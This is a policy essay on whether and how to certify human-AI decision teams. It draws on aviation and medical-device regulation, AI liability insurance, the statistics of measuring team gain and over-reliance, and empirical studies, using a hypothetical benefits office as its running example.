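In cooperation, the system helps the pilot achieve the pilot's own goal, and the two don't need a shared picture of the situation. Collaboration requires that shared picture and much more communication. EASA's example is a descent in which the system controls speed, using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim. Either could do a given task, but never both at once. This rule would be useful elsewhere, because when two parties each expect the other to check something, both may fail to check it.

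The guidance then lists objectives for the company applying for approval, which must identify the intended users, their responsibilities, and the training and skills it assumes they have. The more ambitious objectives concern what the system can do for the pilot. It should detect when a pilot under heavy workload has chosen a poor plan, suggest a better one with reasons, and handle a rejection. When something fails, it should diagnose the fault, explain the cause, propose a remedy and warn of the consequences. In an emergency, it should detect hurried decisions, perhaps from stress in the pilot's voice. If it talks with the pilot, it should detect signs in the pilot's replies and actions that a message may have been misunderstood.

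These objectives describe abilities that designers should build into the system, but they don't include a minimum rate at which the pilot and the system together must reach the right decision. Pilots could habitually reject a system's excellent alternatives or accept its poor ones. EASA recognises the second danger. It expects people to rely on AI more as it becomes more reliable, which would make errors more likely when it fails. In the notation of the benefits office example, *c* may fall as *a* rises.

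EASA's 2024 guidance would also limit the risk by keeping machine learning, at first, out of components at the two highest assurance levels, which apply where a failure could do the most damage. It covers only models that don't keep learning after approval. Aviation has the further advantage that regulators license pilots and approve the airlines that train them. When a manufacturer assumes that a pilot has certain skills, someone else has examined that pilot, whereas there is no licence for using a claims assistant.

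None of this guidance is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal rule proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes human factors, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. The group that helped draft the first proposal included the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. The companies in the group know the technology but also have an interest in rules their products can meet.

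In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance for comment. The draft extends to Level 3, where the human may be far away or absent.

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It also wrote that tools may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. An office would not meet that condition by having a caseworker review every recommendation if the caseworker sees the recommendation first and has only a few minutes per claim, because that review is not independent.

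### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and taught the aviation industry to ask whether the human role is realistic. On both flights, a faulty sensor led flight control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS was conventional software, not AI, but its approval depended on an assumption about what pilots would do when it went wrong.

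In a September 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted MCAS command and counter it with the ordinary controls and a procedure they already knew. Because of this assumption, Boeing classed the failure as "major" in normal flight rather than "catastrophic". Under the usual certification guidance, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. Assuming that pilots will cope can therefore raise the acceptable failure rate 10,000-fold.

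Boeing tested pilots' responses in simulator sessions that reproduced the movement MCAS would cause, but not the sensor fault behind it. On the real flights, the fault also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to work out what was wrong amid several alarms, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The Board recommended that the FAA make manufacturers consider the effect of all the alerts together, and that it develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots.

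The Indonesian aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. If they had been the only crew in a certification test, the aircraft would have passed. A verifier therefore needs to test a range of ordinary users, whether pilots or caseworkers.

A US House committee later reported that Boeing had more worrying evidence, which it did not share with the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

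The FAA knew less than it should have partly because of *delegated certification*. US law allows it to authorise a unit inside a manufacturer, whose members the company still pays, to carry out checks and approve some of the work on its behalf. This makes sense because the FAA could not hire enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. But an international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. Congress tightened the system in 2020, partly by requiring the FAA to approve the individual members of these units.

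The case counts against trusting a certificate merely because a public regulator issued it, but it also shows what public regulators can do that a voluntary scheme cannot. Regulators grounded the aircraft around the world within days of the second crash, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. Before it returned to service, regulators had airline pilots from several countries, with different levels of experience, try the revised procedures in a simulator. This test of people and software together could have been done before the aircraft first carried passengers.

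When the developer of a benefits assistant certifies its own product under the AI Act, it will make a similar assumption, that caseworkers will catch the serious errors. No regulator has to review that assumption before the product goes on sale. A fair test would resemble the conditions in which caseworkers miss errors, with out-of-date register data, a queue of claims and a ringing phone.

### Medical devices

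Medical regulators have stated the goal more plainly than anyone else. In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's medicines and devices regulator published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under the seventh, developers of a model with a human in the loop should focus on the performance of the human-AI team, not just the model in isolation. The principles aren't binding, but some US device rules put this one into practice.

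The FDA's 2020 rules for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images require evidence that the software helps people read the images better. The usual evidence is a *reader study*, in which several radiologists read the same scans with and without the software, often weeks apart so that they don't remember the cases. Using many readers and scans makes it less likely that an improvement reflects only one weak radiologist or a few easy cases. The FDA's guidance also recommends testing the software alone.

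In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks developers of other AI devices for a broader range of evidence. They should describe the intended users, their training, the workflow and how much the device automates. They should also report performance for different groups of patients, with statistical uncertainty, and, where mistakes could cause serious harm, test whether people can use the device safely.

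The reader study is the closest thing in current regulation to certifying a human-AI team, but it uses an easier comparison than the team gain. Suppose radiologists find 75 of 100 cancers unaided and 82 with the software, while the software alone finds 88, all with the same number of false alarms. The software could pass because the radiologists find seven more cancers with it. But the team finds six fewer than the software alone, a team gain of minus six, because the radiologists dismissed some correct warnings. The FDA could see this by comparing the team's results with the software's, but the rule doesn't require the team to beat the software. There may still be good reasons to keep a radiologist, such as noticing problems the software wasn't built to find.

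A 2016 US act also exempts certain software that makes recommendations to health professionals from device regulation, provided the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and is not meant to rely mainly on the recommendation itself. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. It makes sense for a program that quotes a clinical guideline, which a doctor can look up, but is more doubtful when the doctor has 15 patients waiting. A test of the team would measure whether doctors actually review the basis, which the exemption does not require.

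The EU AI Act's requirements may shrink for medical devices. The amended Act requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that developers can skip the overlapping parts. The Commission could limit Article 14, on human oversight, among other provisions. Limiting it would be harmless if device law tested human oversight at least as well, and the Commission should have to show that it does. Notified bodies are also getting new procedural rules for assessing medical devices, which should make assessments more predictable for manufacturers, according to Roy in *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments*.

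Even a good reader study covers only a narrow set of conditions. Its radiologists know they are in a study, and their readings don't affect any patient's treatment. Once the FDA has cleared the software, a hospital can use it with less experienced staff, a heavier workload or a different screen layout, and the FDA generally doesn't regulate how doctors practise. The hospital would have to run its own test to find out whether its radiologists improve as much as those in the study did.

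## The case against certificates: insure the risk, or wait for standards

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, concludes that insurers should do the verifying. An insurer that wrongly approves a hospital's software or a benefits office has to pay the claims, while a verifier that makes the same mistake may lose its reputation, and perhaps its licence, but usually keeps its fee. Other critics object that certificates may make people careless, or that laws have been passed before the standards are ready.

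### Putting the insurer's money at risk

Weil, a law professor, expects verifiers that developers choose and pay to become more lenient over time, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008. Suppose a verifier charges $50,000 to check a system, passes it after too easy a test, and the system's owner later has to pay $2 million in damages. The verifier keeps its fee, whereas an insurer that charged $50,000 to cover the same system would lose $1.95 million. A government could remove lenient verifiers only if it could check their technical judgments, and then it would have less need of private verifiers.

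Supporters of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil points out that fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but he thinks this works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they want a serious test. Frontier AI often endangers people who didn't buy it. The same is true of software in a benefits office, where the city is the buyer but claimants suffer when they are wrongly refused.

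Under Weil's proposal, frontier developers would have to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but leave insurers to evaluate the models, either themselves or through firms that answered to them. Policies would last a year. A major change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger a new assessment, but ordinary updates would not. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more. Unlike the early version of California's SB 813, the scheme would not protect developers from lawsuits.

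Cover has to be compulsory because a company can't lose more than it has. If *p* is the yearly chance of a disaster, *L* the damage and *K* the money available to pay for it, then

expected yearly payout = *p* × min(*L*, *K*)

Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion and has a 1% chance per year of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If it had to carry $50 billion of insurance, an insurer able to pay would charge at least $500 million a year, and the developer would have a reason to reduce the whole risk.

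The insurer can run out of money too. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, which no private insurer could pay. He accepts that for such disasters an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of extreme risks.

Several proposals would raise more money to cover catastrophic losses. Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the losses from a catastrophe that any of them causes, as US nuclear operators must. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes adding an industry pool and federal reinsurance on top of compulsory private cover. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a regular return for putting up money that would cover losses from a defined disaster.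 All of these would benefit victims, but if taxpayers cover losses above some limit without charging for it, developers and insurers have less reason to prevent those losses.

### What insurers check, and what they exclude

The best evidence against Weil comes from cyber insurance. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a 2012 meeting where US officials looked for ways to expand that market, hoping it would spread good security practices. The market grew, but most insurers came to base premiums on a company's revenue and industry, and better security often brought no discount. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which might show that a company used multi-factor authentication but not that it had forgotten to turn it on for old accounts. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 then surprised insurers.

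Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave similarly. Data on past losses are scarce and quickly go out of date, and examining each customer's systems is expensive. Because many companies rely on the same few models, one flaw could lead a large share of an insurer's customers to file claims at once. Cyber insurers responded to that kind of risk by excluding some catastrophes and limiting how much cover they sold.

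Some AI cover exists already. According to Weil, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's back policies for losses from chatbot errors. Google Cloud offers AI cover from Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, but such arrangements are still the exception, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers' exposure to AI agents mostly falls under older kinds of policy without being priced, and that exclusions are growing. Deployers are hard to insure because insurers can't see which models they run or whether the promised controls exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

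Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have started to improve. They now scan customers' systems continuously and require certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. Even crude premiums rise with a company's activity, which discourages reckless expansion. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, though he did the research before joining it.

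Trout's best example is nuclear power. In the 1970s insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. The insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. He also credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve US workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers responsible for injuries. New technology contributed too, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to insurance.

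Both examples involve harms that are easy to notice and a law that makes someone pay for them. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. An insurer has little reason to prevent harms that nobody can sue over.

### The benefits office as a policyholder

Wrong refusals are much harder to notice than reactor accidents. Suppose the office wrongly refuses 300 claims a year and each mistake costs the claimant $4,000, for a total of $1.2 million. If only 15 of those claimants sue and win, the insurer pays $60,000. Halving wrong refusals would save claimants $600,000 but the insurer only about $30,000.

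A lawyer who defeated ten of the 15 lawsuits would save the insurer $40,000 without preventing any wrong refusals. Trout acknowledges this danger. In cyber insurance, lawyers provided by the insurer have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. He thinks only clearer liability and disclosure rules can fix this.

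It may also be unclear whose insurer should pay. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that software developers routinely disclaim all liability in their contracts. If a wrong refusal began with a bad recommendation that a caseworker accepted, the office's insurer might have to pay alone, without having seen how the developer built the model. A guarantee of the model's performance wouldn't help much either, because a guarantee that 95% of recommendations would be right would pay nothing when caseworkers stopped catching the other 5%.

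An office with 40 caseworkers may be too small for an insurer to examine individually. Trout wants frontier developers to form a *mutual*, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders, and cities could do the same. Suppose 20 offices joined, and a thorough examination of one office cost $60,000. Examining five offices at random each year would cost each member $15,000, and each office would have about a 68% chance of being examined at least once in four years. The mutual could reuse its test claims and training materials, but each finding would still apply only to the office examined.

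A mutual of this kind would pay for verification instead of replacing it. Some insurers already seem to take this view. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that an AI insurer helps fund AVERI, an institute that advocates independent audits of frontier models, because audits can show whether companies follow the insurer's standards.

Premiums would be a good test of Weil's argument. Insurers would be doing a verifier's job if offices that caught more bad recommendations paid less than others of the same size, and if offices made fewer wrong refusals after buying cover than similar offices without it. Schwarcz and Wolff would be right if premiums depended only on the number of claims an office handled, or if policies excluded wrong refusals.

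### When a certificate makes people less careful

Even an accurate certificate could do harm if it made people less careful. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a campaigner who works with the group ControlAI, makes a related case against outside evaluations of frontier models. Because experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, the author thinks developers should have to prove that their work is safe. Evaluations reverse that burden of proof, since development continues unless an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. The author knows of no case in which an outside evaluation forced a company to delay or restrict a model, and thinks evaluators in effect help with the companies' public relations.

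Some evaluators acknowledge part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists false confidence, "safety washing" (looking safe without being safe) and overfitting to audits as possible limitations of auditing. A developer that overfits improves its results on whatever the auditor tests and neglects the rest.

Certification could increase errors in the benefits office even if it improved the software. In the opening example, the office made 30 errors in 1,000 claims when caseworkers caught 30 of the 50 bad recommendations. Suppose the developer reduces the bad recommendations to 40 to earn a certificate, and caseworkers check less carefully because the assistant is certified. If they catch only 10 bad recommendations and wrongly overturn four good ones, the office makes 34 errors. With four wrongful overrides, the office does worse than before whenever caseworkers,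 who used to catch 60% of the bad recommendations, catch fewer than 35%. A manager who cancelled the weekly review of 50 decisions because the assistant was certified would make the increase in errors harder to notice.

Several commenters on the ControlAI essay defended evaluators, arguing that it is easier to pass a law when evaluators already know how to carry out the checks. One pointed out that US drug regulation developed in stages before a 1962 law made manufacturers prove that their products were safe and effective. This is a reasonable defence of evaluation as a step towards regulation, but it doesn't show that people stay alert in the meantime.

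*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses false confidence more directly. It proposes four assurance levels for audits of developers, from a system audit over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. An insurer or regulator could then tell a brief check from a deep one. But a caseworker with 25 claims to decide in a day is unlikely to look up what level 1 means. It would be more useful to tell caseworkers that about four in 100 recommendations are wrong, and which kinds of claim go wrong most often.

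If a certificate covered the whole team, the verifier would measure how many bad recommendations caseworkers caught, and could measure this again after the office announced the certificate. The false-assurance argument is therefore much stronger against certificates for models than against certificates for human-AI teams that are regularly retested. Doing without certificates does not guarantee vigilance either. For years, Michigan used its MiDAS system to accuse people of fraud without any human involvement.

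An experiment in the office could test the argument. A researcher could tell a random half of the caseworkers about the certificate, then give both halves test claims with bad recommendations. If each group had 200 claims, and the caseworkers who knew about the certificate caught 45% of the bad recommendations while the others caught 60%, the difference would be about three times the standard error. The study would still need more claims, and enough caseworkers, to allow for differences between individuals. If both groups caught about the same share, the certificate probably isn't making caseworkers much less careful. Managers and regulators might still relax, so the researcher should also check whether reviews and inspections became less frequent after certification.

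### Too early, and in too many versions

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's SB 813 and AB 1405. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the group said the bills would create a California-specific system of auditing and standards while national and international standards were still developing, and could add to regulatory fragmentation. OpenAI supported both bills, though it also asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

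Separate state requirements could be expensive. If a small company sold its claims assistant in ten states and each required its own $60,000 audit, the company would pay $600,000 for ten checks of much the same software. A large competitor could afford that, but the small company might leave some of the states, and benefits offices there would have fewer products to choose from. Early rules could also commit verifiers to poor methods. Europe still has no finished standard on human oversight that a state could borrow, and Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to staff strong verifiers.

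One solution is the federal FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that would license verifiers nationally and stop states from passing new laws on third-party audits of frontier developers, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Since those limits concern developers, states could apparently still write different rules for auditing benefits offices.

California's laws impose little of this cost so far, because they don't require anyone to hire an IVO. Waiting for standards can also mean losing useful evidence. Schwarcz and Wolff note that California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to report data breaches, but Congress didn't pass a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure until 2022. In between, much of the information that could have shown which security measures worked was never collected. People writing standards for human-AI teams will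 similarly need results from early, imperfect tests, which is a good reason to run voluntary trials before making audits compulsory.

Two states could test whether the methods are ready by having their verifiers examine the same office independently. If one verifier found that 3% of a set of refusals were wrong and the other found 6%, a compulsory certificate would be premature. If they agreed, the states could accept each other's findings and avoid most of the duplication.

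Another objection is that the law already deals with bad decisions. A wrong refusal breaks the benefits rules whether a caseworker or a program caused it, and the claimant can appeal. Kalkar and colleagues concede that a developer's internal testing or compliance with existing sector rules can sometimes be enough. Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that making companies liable even when they weren't careless would raise prices, making customers pay for cover that many already have through policies such as health insurance. That concern is weaker for benefits claimants, who are unlikely to have insurance against a wrong refusal.

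But lawsuits and appeals don't produce better tests. A post from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author favours making liability the centrepiece of AI governance, accepts that liability alone can't solve public-good problems such as underinvestment in safety research. A good method for testing caseworkers who use AI is a small-scale public good, because the first office pays to develop it and every other office can copy it.

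Appeals also help only the people who make them. The city's audit department could recheck a random sample of refusals and count how many of the wrong ones had already been reversed on appeal. If the sample suggested that appeals had quickly corrected 250 of the year's 300 wrong refusals, an outside verifier might add little. If appeals had corrected only 30, the other 270 claimants would still be without the benefit they were owed.

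## Can the performance of a human-AI team be measured?

Anyone who wants to certify, insure or recheck the benefits office needs to know how well its caseworkers and software decide claims together. *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* is the AI vendor OwnYourAI's summary of interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. It reports that the experts wanted certificates for medical decision aids to cover the whole human-AI team. Kalkar and colleagues say further research is needed on how best to evaluate AI in use.

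The arithmetic of a yes-or-no decision shows what such a method has to detect.

### When a team beats the AI alone

As before, *a* is the share of recommendations that are right, *f* the share of right ones that caseworkers wrongly overturn, and *c* the share of wrong ones that they catch. The team is more accurate than the AI alone if

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c* > *a*

Subtracting *a* from both sides and rearranging gives (1 − *a*)*c* > *af*. In other words, caseworkers must correct more bad recommendations than they spoil good ones. Dividing both sides by *f*(1 − *a*) gives the condition as a ratio:

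*c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

Suppose an AI assistant is right on 90% of claims, a little worse than the one in the opening example. Caseworkers wrongly overturn 5% of its right recommendations and correct 30% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 claims, they overturn 45 of the 900 right recommendations and correct 30 of the 100 wrong ones. The team gets 885 claims right, or 88.5%, while the AI alone would have got 900. To beat the AI alone, the caseworkers would have to correct more than 45% of its wrong recommendations.

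The better the AI, the harder this becomes. The table keeps *f* at 5%.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Catches needed per wrongful override, as a ratio of rates (*c*/*f*) | Share of bad recommendations caseworkers must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | More than 4 | More than 20% |
| 90% | More than 9 | More than 45% |
| 95% | More than 19 | More than 95% |
| 99% | More than 99 | Impossible |

When an AI is right 99% of the time, caseworkers who caught every error would still lower overall accuracy if they wrongly overturned more than about 1% of its correct recommendations.

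The team gain also depends on how well people do alone. If unaided caseworkers get 85% of claims right, the assistant improves their accuracy by 3.5 points, but the team gain is −1.5 points because it is measured against the AI alone, which is more accurate than the unaided caseworkers. Researchers call an improvement over unaided people *augmentation* and a positive team gain *synergy*. A vendor can truthfully advertise augmentation even when there is no synergy.

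Accuracy counts every error equally, but the office may want to give some errors more weight. Suppose the AI's 100 errors are 60 wrong refusals and 40 wrong approvals, while the team's 115 errors are 40 wrong refusals and 75 wrong approvals. The team is less accurate but wrongly refuses 20 fewer people. If a wrong refusal is more than 1.75 times as bad as a wrong approval, the team does less harm. Testing can't determine how much weight each type of error should get, so legislators or the regulator should set the weights before the verifier starts. Otherwise, the office could choose whichever weights made its results look best.

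### How many claims a verifier needs

Telling 88.5% from 90% takes a surprisingly large test. The simplest design gives one set of claims to the AI alone and a different set to the team. By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of finding a real one. If the two accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of claims in each group is approximately

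*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For the benefits office, this comes to about 6,700 claims per group, or 6,800 with a common correction. Forty caseworkers who each decide 25 claims a day would finish both groups in about three weeks. Establishing the right answers is the expensive part. An expert who needs 20 minutes per claim would take more than two years to recheck 13,400 claims. To detect a difference half as large, the verifier would need four times as many claims.

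A *paired* design, which compares the AI and the team on the same claims, takes far less work. The software makes a recommendation on every claim, so the log already contains the AI-alone result. When a caseworker accepts the recommendation, the AI and the team are either both right or both wrong, so they can differ only on claims where the caseworker overturns it. In the example, caseworkers overturn the recommendation on 7.5% of claims (4.5% wrongly and 3% rightly). The verifier needs about 2,600 claims in total, but an expert has to recheck only the 200 or so where the recommendation was overturned.

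A verifier can tell from the 200 rechecks whether the caseworkers improve on the AI, but not how many bad recommendations they miss, because those are among the recommendations they accepted, which weren't rechecked. To estimate *c* to within about five points either way, the verifier needs roughly 320 bad recommendations. Finding that many would take about 3,200 ordinary claims if the AI were right 90% of the time, and about 32,000 if it were right 99% of the time. The verifier also can't tell from the log how caseworkers would do without the software, but could test this by withholding recommendations on a random selection of claims. Distinguishing 85% accuracy without the AI from 88.5% with it would take about 1,470 claims in each group.

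Results from the same caseworker also tend to be similar, since one person may be responsible for many of the bad overrides. If the correlation between a caseworker's results is only 0.02, 40 caseworkers can never provide more information than 40/0.02 = 2,000 independent claims, however many they decide, and the paired design needs 2,600. A verifier certifying only these 40 people could ignore this correlation, having observed all of them. To certify offices of this kind, the verifier would also need to observe caseworkers from other offices.

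Checking a fixed limit takes fewer claims than proving a team gain, but the result still depends partly on chance. When the invented office retested its refusals, the verifier found 12 wrong ones in 500, or 2.4%, against a limit of 3%. An office with a true rate of about 3.8% would have 12 or fewer roughly one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 3%, the verifier could accept no more than 8 wrong refusals in 500. Under that stricter rule, an office with a true rate of 2.4% would fail about five times in six. A larger sample reduces both risks, and the regulator needs to state in the requirement which error it would rather make.

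### What experiments have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The second difference is small by convention, with a Hedges' *g* of −0.23. Hedges' *g* is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores.

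The average hides a difference across the experiments: teams beat both the person and the AI when the person was the stronger of the two (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). In a study that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, people did two tasks with help from an AI that was 73% accurate at each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, 4 points below the AI alone. When identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, 9 points above their own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to distrust the AI.

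Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of generative AI that covers 1,955 results from 420 papers and will update itself as new studies appear. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The margins of error of the two meta-analyses overlap, so it isn't clear that team gains have become worse. But the average gain is still negative even with more capable models, as we would expect from the formula if people kept overturning good answers.

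Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest, more than nine in ten, cannot show a team gain, and a verifier who copied the usual design would have the same problem. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Individual entries are therefore less reliable than in a conventional review, though an almost entirely different set of studies gave the same broad result.

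Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger improvements over unaided people, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. These findings come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain them. Both ideas are worth testing in the office, but the evidence is too weak to justify requiring every assistant to explain itself. Results also varied so much between experiments that neither average could replace a test of a particular office.

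### The gap between a chatbot's answer and a patient's

The randomised study *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) shows how large the gap between a model and its users can be when people seek medical advice. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three chatbots, and a control group used the sources they would normally use at home.

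The chatbots' models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the descriptions directly. People who used the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The team gain, meaning the team's rate minus the model's rate alone, was about −60 percentage points. Users often left out important details, and sometimes did not name the right condition even when a model had mentioned it.

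The researchers also replaced the human users with simulated patients and found that these did not predict the failures of real users. This is a strong reason for a verifier not to certify a team on evidence from simulated caseworkers, even though they would be cheaper than real ones and available at any hour. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but that would also need to be tested with people.

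### A trial with 105,934 women

Swedish researchers have tested a complete human-AI team on real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 105,934 women were randomly assigned to have their breast scans read in one of two ways. In the standard arrangement, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and highlighted suspicious areas for them.

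Mammography screening with AI support found 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%), while standard screening found 262 of 355 (73.8%), according to the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a negative result. An earlier analysis of the trial found that radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

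The trial's main measure was the number of cancers found between screenings, since these often include ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer with AI. The uncertainty ranged from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not establish a reduction. It did show that screening with AI was not more than 20% worse on this measure, the margin the researchers had set in advance.

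This study comes close to providing what a certificate for a human-AI team would need. The researchers fixed the division of work, tested it in ordinary screening and followed the women for two years to find out what the radiologists had missed. They did not include AI reading alone, so nobody can calculate the team gain or tell whether the radiologists added anything to the AI's accuracy. Gommers said the study doesn't support replacing radiologists, because at least one still read every scan.

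The trial also took nearly five years to produce full results. Women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, and the full results appeared in January 2026. They apply to version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara, as Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. The trial used one type of scanner in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Its results would not cover a hospital with a newer version and junior staff.

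A missed tumour usually becomes apparent eventually, which helps a verifier check cancer diagnoses. But a tenant wrongly refused housing benefit may never appeal, and the office would never learn of the mistake. For these claims, the verifier must pay experts to work out the right answer, and experts disagree. If two experts reached different conclusions on 5% of claims, that would be more than three times the 1.5-point difference between the team and the AI. The verifier should therefore have two experts separately recheck a sample, without seeing the recommendation or the original decision, and publish how often they agreed.

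### Measuring over-reliance

The most direct way to measure over-reliance is to give people some recommendations that are known to be wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

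This was a small experiment with no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the advice did more good than harm. But it shows that a training certificate is poor evidence that someone will catch errors. This matters because offices can produce training records much more easily than test results.

People can also trust an AI too little. The nonprofit caseworkers described at the beginning scored about 76% when they saw suggestions that were 96 to 100% accurate. By the formula, they must have rejected at least a fifth of the correct suggestions. A test made up only of wrong suggestions would have missed this and given high scores to caseworkers who rejected everything, so the verifier needs both *c* and *f*.

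The rate of planted errors can also distort the result. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images similar to baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If caseworkers behave similarly, they will be more alert in a test where half of the recommendations are wrong than in their normal work. Planting errors at their natural rate avoids this but requires more test claims. The claims should be fictitious, or the verifier should correct any wrong decision before it reaches a claimant.

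Announcing a certificate may also affect vigilance. OwnYourAI summarises another study in which people's vigilance before they used an AI system averaged 3.67 if it was certified and 3.87 if it wasn't. The difference is small, and lower vigilance at the start doesn't prove that people later missed more errors. The experiment in which only half of the caseworkers hear about a certificate would show whether hearing about it makes them miss more.

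### Should the law require proof?

Much of the law on human oversight assumes that a person can catch a machine's mistakes. Regulators made the same assumption about pilots and the 737 MAX. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. The policies may then make matters worse by justifying the use of faulty algorithms and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame onto front-line staff.

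Green would reverse the burden of proof. A government agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight worked. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For the benefits office, the city would need estimates of *c* and *f* based on caseworkers with a realistic workload, not just a policy stating that "the caseworker decides".

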